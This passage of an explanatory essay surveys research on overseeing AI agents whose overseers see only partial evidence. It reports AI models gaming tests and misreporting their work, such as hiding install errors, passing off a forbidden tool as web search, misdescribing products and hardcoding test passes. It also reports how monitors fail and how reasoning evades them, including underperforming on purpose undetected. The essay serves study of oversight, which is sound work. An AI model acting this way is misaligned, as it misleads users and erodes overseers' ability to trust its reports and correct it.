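A should now stop after installing the drivers, but to B, stopping looks like a hidden failure. RLHF therefore selects an attempt that fails nine times out of ten, because B prefers a visible failure to a log that B suspects is hiding one.

Making B more trusting doesn't help. If p_H were 0, B would value stopping at 1 and the attempt with hidden errors at 2. The attempt either leaves the same log as stopping or produces a visible success, so B always values it more than stopping. Lang and colleagues show that RLHF cannot find the best policy at any value of p_H if the chance of success is above zero but below one third.

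In the second example, A doesn't have to suppress anything. It installs the programming language Python and can then try to add NumPy, a package for numerical work, which succeeds half the time. The usual installation command prints only errors, so a success leaves the same log as not trying. A verbose command confirms successes, but in a long log that the user would rather not read. Compared with having only Python installed, adding NumPy gains 5 points, or 4 with the long log, and a failed attempt loses 1 point.

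| What A does after installing Python | True gain | Gain B believes in if it thinks silence means success with 90% probability | The same, with 10% probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops | 0 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| Uses the usual command | 2.0 | 1.75 | −0.25 |
| Uses the talkative command | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

If B is trusting, A does nothing and still gets credit for NumPy, but if B is suspicious, A uses the verbose command and loses half a point to prove that it did the work. A's best choice changes at 30%, and it is never the usual command, however much B trusts A.

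B might try to compensate by ranking logs by something other than its honest estimate of their value. Another of the paper's examples, put here in terms of software, shows that this can fail too. Suppose A can choose a genuine installation that prints a success message 99 times in 100 and an error otherwise, a fake that always prints the success message, or a useless command that always prints the error. If B prefers the success message, the fake wins because it never prints an error. If B prefers the error, the useless command wins. The genuine installation never ranks first, although it is the best choice.

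### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

Lang and colleagues measure how much B overestimates or underestimates each run. E⁺(π) is the average overestimate across the runs that policy π produces, and E⁻(π) is the average underestimate. They then define two failures by comparing a policy with a reference, which here is the best policy by the user's standards.

A policy shows *deceptive inflation* relative to a reference policy if B overestimates it more than the reference policy and its J_obs is also higher. Hiding the CUDA errors is an example, since it raises the average overestimate from 0 to 1.5.

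A policy shows *overjustification* if B underestimates it less than B underestimates the reference policy, and its J is lower than the reference policy's. The doomed CUDA attempt is an example because it reduces the average underestimate from 5.4 to 0 and lowers J by 3.5 points. Lang and colleagues compare this to a PhD student who spends all of a weekly one-hour meeting with an adviser going through last week's work in detail. The adviser learns more about the work, but they have no time left to plan what comes next.

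Overjustification has the same cause, even though B ends up with an accurate picture. The best policy produces a log that B can't distinguish from the log of something worse, so A does better with a policy that B can recognise as decent.

Their main theorem is that one of these failures must occur whenever RLHF selects a policy that is worse than the best one, provided that each run always produces the same log. The proof rests on one identity:

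$$J_{\text{obs}}(\pi)-J(\pi)=E^{+}(\pi)-E^{-}(\pi)$$

RLHF selects the policy with the highest J_obs. If that policy has a lower J than the best policy, its J_obs − J must be larger, so B must overestimate it more (deceptive inflation), underestimate it less (overjustification), or both. Both happen when B trusts a silent log at 90% and A skips NumPy, with the average overestimate rising from 0 to 4.5 and the average underestimate falling from 0.25 to 0.

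The theorem sorts bad outcomes into two kinds but doesn't establish how common or how large they are. The term "deceptive" doesn't imply intention here. In one of the paper's examples, a run sometimes begins in a bad state by chance, and RLHF favours a policy that conceals this. In another, B overestimates the best policy, so the size of B's error is a poor guide to the harm.

### Working back from what B believed

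A developer who knew B's beliefs could try to correct for them. In the NumPy example, suppose B thinks a silent log has a 10% chance of meaning success and rates that log 0.5 points above Python alone. The developer can work out from logs with only one explanation that stopping after Python adds nothing. If v is the value of a silent success, then 0.1 × v + 0.9 × 0 = 0.5, so v is 5. An agent trained with that value correctly uses the usual command.

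The same method fails in the CUDA example. A successful installation prints the same message whether or not A used the command that hides errors, so B's choices reveal only an average value for the two kinds of success. If B thinks both are equally likely, its choices fit a value of 10 for each just as well as they fit −10 for success with the ordinary command and 30 for success with the command that hides errors. An agent trained on the second pair of values would hide errors.

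Lang and colleagues state exactly when this problem arises. Let M be the table of B's beliefs, which turns the returns of runs into the values of logs, and let Γ turn the rewards of states into the returns of runs. B's choices determine U, apart from an added constant that makes no difference to A, if and only if

$$\ker M\cap\operatorname{im}\Gamma=\{0\}$$

There must be no change to the rewards that alters the return of some run but leaves the value of every log the same. They call the set of such changes the ambiguity.

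They tried the correction in four simulated settings, two for each example. Standard RLHF found the best policy in none of them, and the corrected version found it in three. The corrected version failed in the first CUDA setting, where the agent still hid errors. In the other CUDA setting, some ambiguity remained, and they attribute the success to luck. Ambiguity can also make the correction harmful, as in one of their examples, where some values that fit B's choices lead to a worse policy than uncorrected RLHF would select.

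The developer's estimate of B's beliefs will never be exact. Lang and colleagues prove that, if there is no ambiguity, a small enough error in the assumed beliefs causes only a small error in U. How small it has to be depends on the case. In the calculation for NumPy, assuming 8% instead of 10% gives v = 6.25, but assuming 5% gives v = 10, twice the correct value.

People don't form a probability for every possible run of a complicated program, so *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) assumes that they think in terms of features, such as whether a package works. The value of a run is then the sum of its features, each weighted by how much the overseer cares about it.

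Suppose B cares about whether the package works and whether A hid errors, and after seeing a clean log, it assigns each a probability of 0.5 (the numbers are invented). B gives the log a score of 0.2. This score fits values of 1 for a working package and −0.6 for hidden errors, but it also fits values of 0.4 and 0. If the developer shows B another log that convinces it that the package works and that A hid nothing, and B gives that log a score of 1, only the first pair of values fits both scores. Lang and Forré prove that the ambiguity disappears if B's beliefs across all the logs are varied enough that the features of every possible run can be written as a weighted sum of them. The beliefs don't have to be correct, as long as the developer knows what they are.

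However, even after B's feedback has revealed that hidden errors are worth −0.6, the developer still has to find the runs that contain them. That is feasible for an error log, which a program can recover from the machine. It is much harder for a feature such as the correctness of a mathematical proof, which Lang and Forré give as an example of something a person may be unable to judge. They suggest looking for the features in the internal representations of large AI models. These representations would only need to approximate the features people use. Lang and Forré present no experiments, and their suggestion relies on reading a model's knowledge correctly, as the reporter in the vault was supposed to do.

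### Scoring after the outcome is known

B's beliefs matter less if B scores only after finding out what happened. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with chatbots that advise customers. A shopping assistant tells B directly how things went, and Lang and colleagues had left out agents of that kind. The assistant can see the features of three products, while the customer has to ask about them. A customer who believes an overly favourable description will probably rate the conversation highly and then buy the wrong thing.

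One set of models was trained on ratings given right after the conversation. Another set was trained on ratings given after a language model had simulated what would happen following the purchase, such as whether the product met the customer's requirement. The same language model also stood in for the customer during training. A purchase scored −1 in true utility if it failed the requirement, and otherwise up to 1, depending on how its price compared with that of the cheapest suitable product. Buying nothing scored 0.

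When models were trained on immediate ratings, satisfaction rose while true utility fell below zero. One of these models told a customer who needed an 8K screen that two of the televisions had one, when none did. A model trained with simulated outcomes correctly said that none had one.

Liang and colleagues then had 200 people use the two kinds of chatbot. Participants rated the service after deciding what to buy and again after learning whether their purchase met the requirement. Buyers could then return the product, and a return counted as regret.

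| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after simulated outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret | 64% | 23% |

The first row is the most informative because people found the two chatbots about equally good until they learned the outcome. A developer relying on the ratings in that row would have had no reason to choose the better one.

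Simulated outcomes help because the simulator doesn't receive what the chatbot told the customer. A false claim about a television can change the customer's expectations without changing the simulator's prediction. Liang and colleagues argue that this holds even when the simulator is inaccurate. That seems right for false claims, though a chatbot could still learn to recommend products whose faults the simulator tends to miss.

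For the error log, the equivalent is to run the software before scoring. In the simple version at the start, suppose B learns with probability d whether the installation worked, and otherwise gives a clean log 0.9 as before. Hiding the result then earns an average of

$$0.5\,d+0.9\,(1-d)=0.9-0.4\,d$$

This is above the honest average of 0.5 unless d is 1, so occasional checks reduce the gain from hiding but don't eliminate it. If B also scores every hidden failure it discovers at −1, hiding averages 0.9(1 − d), and honesty scores higher once d is above 44%.

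The outcome also has to appear in time and in a form B can recognise. It is easy to tell whether a television has an 8K screen, but a backdoor may do nothing for years. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that one simple simulation may not capture a long, multi-stage process.

### A monitor that reads the whole record

In many tasks a record of A's actions exists, but B sees only the result because reading the whole record would take too long. In *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) have a second AI system read the record. They object that correcting for an overseer's beliefs requires someone to specify those beliefs by hand, which doesn't work for open-ended tasks in ordinary language.

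The earlier result means that a worse policy can look best only if B's errors favour it by at least as much as it loses in true return. In the first CUDA setting, hiding errors lowers the true return by 0.5 points, but B overrates it by 1.5, so it looks 1 point better than leaving them visible. An average penalty of just over 1 point for hiding errors would therefore be enough to make honesty score higher.

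Li and colleagues set the penalty by training a monitor alongside the agent. The monitor reads the full record, names any deceptive behaviour and quotes the evidence. A fixed verifier checks the accusation and, if it confirms it, lowers the agent's reward. Li and colleagues prove that the agent and the monitor both do best by being honest if the penalties are large enough and the verifier's errors small enough.

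In one experiment, small language models answered questions with access to a forbidden tool that supplied the answers. Before training, they used the tool in fewer than 1% of cases. After training on their answers alone, all three models used it almost every time. In 5% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, they also passed the result off as an ordinary web search. Models trained with the monitor did not use the tool and answered 38% to 47% of the questions correctly.

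Training the monitor mattered, since an untrained version of it left use of the tool at 25% to 97%. In runs with another fixed monitor, deception fell at first, then rose sharply as the agent found wording that got past the monitor.

The method supplies B with observations that were already in the record. It would catch a command that discards error messages, because the command is in the record, but a string made from a hidden x would still look random if A had never written x down. The verifier also has to be reliable. Among other checks, it runs a simple text search to confirm that the evidence the monitor quotes appears in the record. When Li and colleagues removed this search, the verifier approved about half of the monitor's false accusations, and the agent went back to using the forbidden tool almost every time.

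## Experiments with human judges and visible reasoning

The shopping chatbots earned good ratings by misdescribing televisions that the customer couldn't inspect. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training on approval also makes wrong answers more convincing when the judge has everything needed to check them but only a few minutes to do it.

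The experiments used two tasks with known answers. In the first, a model read a passage, picked one of two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. Several people working without a time limit had determined the correct answers. In the second, the model wrote a Python program to solve a problem that came with about 34 tests. U is 1 if the answer is correct or the program passes every test, and 0 otherwise.

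The judges were 35 experienced readers and ten students who knew Python. The readers had three minutes per question, but an average passage would take about 15 minutes to read, so they could only look up parts of it. The students had ten minutes per program and could run it. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts.

As is usual in RLHF, the reward during training came from substitutes for the human judges. For the reading task, Wen and colleagues tried two models that imitate human ratings. For the programming task, the reward was 1 if the program passed the two simplest tests, because judges in a pilot study had mostly relied on two or three simple tests they wrote themselves. This reward correlated with a judge's verdict almost as well as another judge's verdict did (0.59, compared with 0.63).

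| Task and source of the reward | Change in approval | Wrong answers approved before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings of similar answers | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general chatbot preferences | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. The last two columns cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so harder questions can't explain the rise. Less effort can't explain it either, because the judges spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests. In the first reading experiment, the judges' overall error rate rose from 42.9% to 58.5%, worse than random guessing.

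The trained reading models invented more plausible quotations and statistics, and stopped arguing for both answers at once. The trained programming model wrote code that was hard to follow, so the judges relied on their tests. One of its programs passed every test a judge wrote, but only 26.8% of the full set. The untrained model's program for the same problem failed the judge's first test but passed 58.3% of the full set.

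Wen and colleagues also trained models using true correctness as the reward. Those models became more accurate, and the judges' approval of wrong answers rose much less. This suggests that most of the problem came from the flawed reward rather than from reinforcement learning itself.

### A model that could not see the story

These models were small even for 2024, and the reading results look considerably weaker now. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and reran part of the experiment. They found that during training the model received only about the first tenth of an average passage. According to a check by GPT-4o, that was too little to determine the answer to 86% to 88% of the questions. The reward model received none of the passage, so it could not favour correct answers. The trained model could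 therefore learn almost nothing except persuasion. In the rerun, it chose the same answer letter about 98% of the time.

Chandna and colleagues then gave both models the full passage, switched to a newer model and let it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original experiment. When they shortened the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy hardly improved, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text therefore explains why the model failed to improve, but the decline in accuracy seems to have depended on something else as well, perhaps the older model.

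They corrected only the version that used general chatbot preferences and did not repeat the study with human judges, so their results don't show how many wrong answers people would have approved after the correction. They also don't dispute that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead.

The reading task is an odd test of informed oversight because the model knew less than the judges about whether its answer was right. The judges had the whole passage, while the model had trained on fragments. The experiment can still show that an agent learns to exploit a judge's weaknesses without any private knowledge of the flaw, which is the unplanned corner-cutting that worries Bowkis and colleagues.

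The programming results are less affected, though about a third of the problem descriptions were cut short and the limit on program length may itself have encouraged dense code. Chandna and colleagues did not rerun this part.

Other work has since found that responses can win more approval while becoming less honest. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), RLHF raised the share of responses with a perfect rating to more than 80%. In a shopping task, it also produced more empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering (misleading someone with true statements). Paltering is hard for an overseer to catch by checking facts, because each fact is correct.

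### Mistakes that the judge happens to reward

Other experiments replace the human judge with a model, which makes it easier to follow the errors through training. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) gives an example from school arithmetic. Randy drew 5 pictures, Peter 8 and Quincy 28, and a small model in training added these up to 31 instead of 41. The strongest judge in the experiment accepted the answer. A person could find this error in seconds, but it is effectively undetectable to an overseer that doesn't redo the addition. Once training had reached a plateau, the strongest judge was accepting 47% to 54% of wrong answers, and the weaker judges 76% to 99%.

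*Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) describes an artificial grader that accepts 35% of wrong answers, chosen by a formula with no pattern that a model could learn. After training, the grader accepted 83% to 85% of the model's wrong answers to the training questions. On new questions it accepted 35% to 36%, the same as chance, because the model had only kept the wrong answers that the grader happened to accept during training.

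The same thing happened with AI judges. On training questions, a judge rewarded its own student's wrong answers 34 percentage points more often than other judges did. A developer who measured a judge's accuracy on another model's answers would therefore overestimate its accuracy on its own student's answers, much as average accuracy was misleading in the example of the 1,000 plans.

The artificial grader's errors did not help the model on new questions. Wen and colleagues' programming model, however, passed tests that judges wrote after its training ended, so it had probably learned something general about what people check.

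### Judges who had already answered the question

Giving a judge more time is one way to improve on a three-minute check. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) used judges who had already spent months on the research questions. The questions came from two unpublished papers, one about the personas of language models and one about detecting changes in tabular data. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing power to write its own paper on each. Researchers who had written the original papers then reviewed the agent's papers as they would conference submissions.

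They rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agent had done all the engineering, but its experiments were too small and it overstated its conclusions. In the second paper, it tried a few signals from inside the model, found none that worked well and concluded that no such signal would help. Viet Nguyen, who had worked on the same problem, called this conclusion "a huge leap". A repeat of that project with GPT-5.6 Sol had much the same faults.

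Whether a conclusion follows from a set of experiments is usually a logical fact, and these judges had already done much of the work needed to derive it. An ordinary conference reviewer has only a few hours for that work. Kirgis and colleagues cite two occasions when NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, had separate committees judge the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions.

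The agents could also consult AI reviewers. The most lenient one recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents gave this too much weight and cited it in their final reports. The agents' own reviewing program never recommended acceptance and raised many of the experts' objections, but it buried them among minor ones.

These flaws were detectable, since less informed reviewers also found many of them. Kirgis and colleagues saw no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented results to get a better score. Both papers were bad, so the study can't show whether the AI reviewers can recognise a good one or just reject everything. The expert judges also knew that an AI system had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approach.

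Judges like these are useful for measuring what agents can do, but they would be hard to use for training. Each question needs someone who has already answered it, so the method doesn't help with the questions people would most want an agent to answer.

### Finding the flaw in the reasoning

Many language models now reason in ordinary words before answering, so B can read A's reasoning without understanding A's architecture, as jessicat had wanted. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a paper by researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and elsewhere, calls this a "new and fragile opportunity".

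B can learn what A knows in this way only if the text contains the relevant reasoning and B can follow it. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) calls these properties coverage and legibility. A proof with every second line missing would have poor coverage, and a complete proof in a private shorthand would have poor legibility.

An agent's visible reasoning can reveal a surprising amount about its cheating. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026), coding agents faced a test that contradicted their instructions, and some cheated to pass it. In 454 of the 467 episodes of cheating, the agent recognised the conflict in its reasoning. In 161 it described its approach as a hack, hardcoding or cheating, and in 163 it considered whether a grader, reviewer or auditor would notice. Models varied widely in what they then told the user. Claude Opus 5.5 and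 Claude Sonnet 5.5 never cheated in 240 episodes, and told the user about the contradictory test in 238 of them.

An overseer who reads only a model's final answer may miss influences that its reasoning reveals. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) studied models that had received misleading hints. When a model's reasoning acknowledged the hint's influence, the answer did not mention it 55.4% of the time. In another 11.8% of cases, neither the reasoning nor the answer acknowledged the hint. The experimenters knew about the hint's influence in these cases only because they had planted it, and someone reading the same reasoning without that knowledge would have had no reason to suspect it.

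A reader may need to read carefully to notice a flaw even when an agent describes it openly. The tasks in *BAITBENCH* (2026) deliberately include shortcuts that raise an agent's score without solving the problem. Two AI judges agreed that the agent had exploited a shortcut in 681 runs. In 291 of these, the agent identified the shortcut but presented it as a successful strategy. A reader who shared the agent's view of success would not object to the shortcut.

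### When the overseer penalises bad reasoning

If B can read a plan to cheat, the obvious next step is to lower the reward for writing one. In 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI studied monitoring reasoning models during training. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) summarizes that work as showing that training against a monitor produces reasoning that evades it.

An example with invented numbers shows the incentive. Suppose honest work on a hard task earns 0.5, cheating earns 1, and the monitor subtracts 1 when it finds a plan to cheat in the reasoning. Cheating openly then earns 0, less than honest work, but cheating without writing about it still earns 1. If A learns to do this in training, it continues to cheat and B loses the evidence it had. The user in the security example lost the alarm in much the same way.

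In June 2026, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, credited OpenAI with refraining from training against the chain of thought. But in its *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, published on 3 September, OpenAI reported that Astra was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra can control its written reasoning better and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. OpenAI called the decrease in monitorability "substantial" in the accompanying model card, as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

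In tests where OpenAI told Astra to evade the monitors, the model could underperform on purpose without detection and sometimes got past the monitors during sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides messages inside innocent-looking reasoning. Most of this evidence comes from such adversarial tests, which show what Astra can do when instructed but not how often it does so unprompted.

OpenAI also reports that Astra is better aligned. In a simulation using more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, it received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. The number of flags depends on two things:

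$$\text{flags} = \text{tasks} \times \text{rate of misbehaviour} \times \text{share detected}$$

The number of flags will halve if a model misbehaves half as often, but also if it misbehaves just as often and monitors catch half the share they used to. The flags alone can't show which happened. OpenAI has other evidence that Astra misbehaves less often, including evaluations of whether it stays within its authorised scope, and monitors see actions as well as reasoning. METR had warned in its June evaluation that if future models showed many fewer undesirable tendencies, it could become more concerned, because the models might have learned to evade detection.

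A model's design could also make its reasoning less readable. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had used looped transformers in Astra. These networks run the same layers repeatedly, so they can do more computation before writing each word. Several safety experts told the magazine that they were less worried about Astra than about the precedent, which could lead other companies to build models whose reasoning no one can read.

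### Readers who see the error and miss it

*Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a jury of three AI judges could recognise a flaw that was present in the text they read. The jury evaluated other models' analyses of possible security holes in computer code. It saw the code, the model's reasoning, its final answer and a reference answer, so it had every observation that mattered.

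The jury had to label each analysis correct, partially correct or incorrect. On the analyses by the smallest of three models, it chose the right label 42% of the time, compared with the 53% it would have scored by always answering "correct". Across all three models, it labeled only 4 of the 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect. With stricter instructions, it rejected nearly everything.

In one case, a model argued that a hidden null character, which marks the end of a piece of text, would make a program set aside too little memory and then overflow it. All three judges accepted the argument, and each of its steps sounds reasonable. To see that it fails, they needed to derive one logical fact, which is that the functions that measure and copy the text all stop at the same null character. The program therefore copies only what it measured.

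Two people who labelled the same analyses agreed with each other moderately well, and much better than the jury agreed with either of them. So people could learn more from the material than this jury could, although they still often disagreed about what was wrong.

Ordinary users seem to do worse. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) describes an experiment in which people judged eight AI answers and earned a bonus for each correct judgment. Those who saw reasoning or an explanation accepted more answers as correct. The rate of false trust, in which people accept a wrong answer, was 41.9% with the full reasoning and 43.6% with a summary. Each group had only 25 people, so the difference between those two figures means little.

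Reasoning that is easier to read doesn't necessarily help people find errors. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025), a study with 100 participants, people found raw reasoning harder to follow than summaries or explanations. But *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026) reports that the presentation people preferred was not the one that helped them find errors, and that simpler reasoning text worked better. Training a model to write reasoning that people like could therefore make its outputs harder to check.

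In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), people who trusted a model more found fewer of its errors. They were poor at noticing missing steps, probably because readers can often fill a gap without realising it is there.

### Paying for honest confessions

B can ask A for a separate report instead of looking for the flaw in A's reasoning. OpenAI researchers tried this in 2025, calling the reports confessions. According to *Split Personality Training*, the model first answers and then writes a confession, which is rewarded for honesty regardless of how well the answer did. The confessions missed relatively little of the misbehaviour in the tests.

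Like Christiano's split objective for the plagiarised analysis, separate rewards remove the penalty for confessing, but someone still has to decide whether a confession is honest. Suppose a simplified judge, not OpenAI's, gives a confession a reward of 1 if it believes the confession and 0 otherwise.

| The flaw in the answer | Reward for admitting it | Reward for denying it |
|---|---|---|
| The judge would find it anyway | 1 | 0 |
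| The judge could confirm it only if told | 1 | 1 |
| The judge could not confirm it even if told | 1 or 0 | 1 |

Only the top row rewards A for admitting a flaw rather than denying it. In the middle row, which includes the string made from a hidden x, lying neither helps nor hurts A, so its behavior depends on whether the honesty it learned from the top row carries over. In the top two rows, a model that admits only the flaws the judge would find scores as well as one that admits every flaw, much as the human simulator scored as well as the direct translator in the vault example.

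Confession training also changes the weights that produce the answer, so it could in theory make the answers worse. *Split Personality Training* avoids this by putting the honest persona in a small add-on that is switched off while the main model writes.

### Flaws that nobody found

All of these experiments need some way to know which outputs are flawed. Wen and colleagues had the full set of tests, the hint experiments had planted hints, and Kirgis and colleagues had people who knew the subject. The experiments count an output as correct if its flaw escapes this stronger check too, as when a program passes all 34 tests but fails on a case that none of them covers. They therefore measure how much a weaker check misses compared with a stronger one, but not what the stronger one misses.

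Statisticians can sometimes estimate how many flaws reviewers have missed. Suppose one reviewer finds 20 flaws and another finds 15, with 10 in common. The second reviewer caught half of the first one's flaws, so if she catches half of all flaws, there are 30 in total. Together they have found 25, which leaves about 5. But this assumes that she is as likely to catch the flaws the first reviewer missed as the ones he found. If there were another 50 flaws that neither could recognise, their lists would be the same and the estimate would still be 5. Training an AI on the reviewers' approval would tend to produce flaws that they can't recognise.

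METR's June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much can depend on the flaws an evaluator finds. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the time a skilled person needs for software tasks that the model completes half the time. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with its standard setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

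| How METR treats the cheating it detected | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | over 270 hours | none given |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. All three come from the same attempts and differ only in how METR scored the cheating it knew about. Any cheating it missed would count as success in every row.

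Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at tasks of a certain length. It succeeds honestly in 30, cheats in 40 and fails in the other 30 (these numbers are invented). An evaluator who detects all the cheating records a success rate of 30%, so tasks of this length are beyond the model's time horizon. An evaluator who detects only half of the cheating records 50% and reports this length as the model's time horizon.
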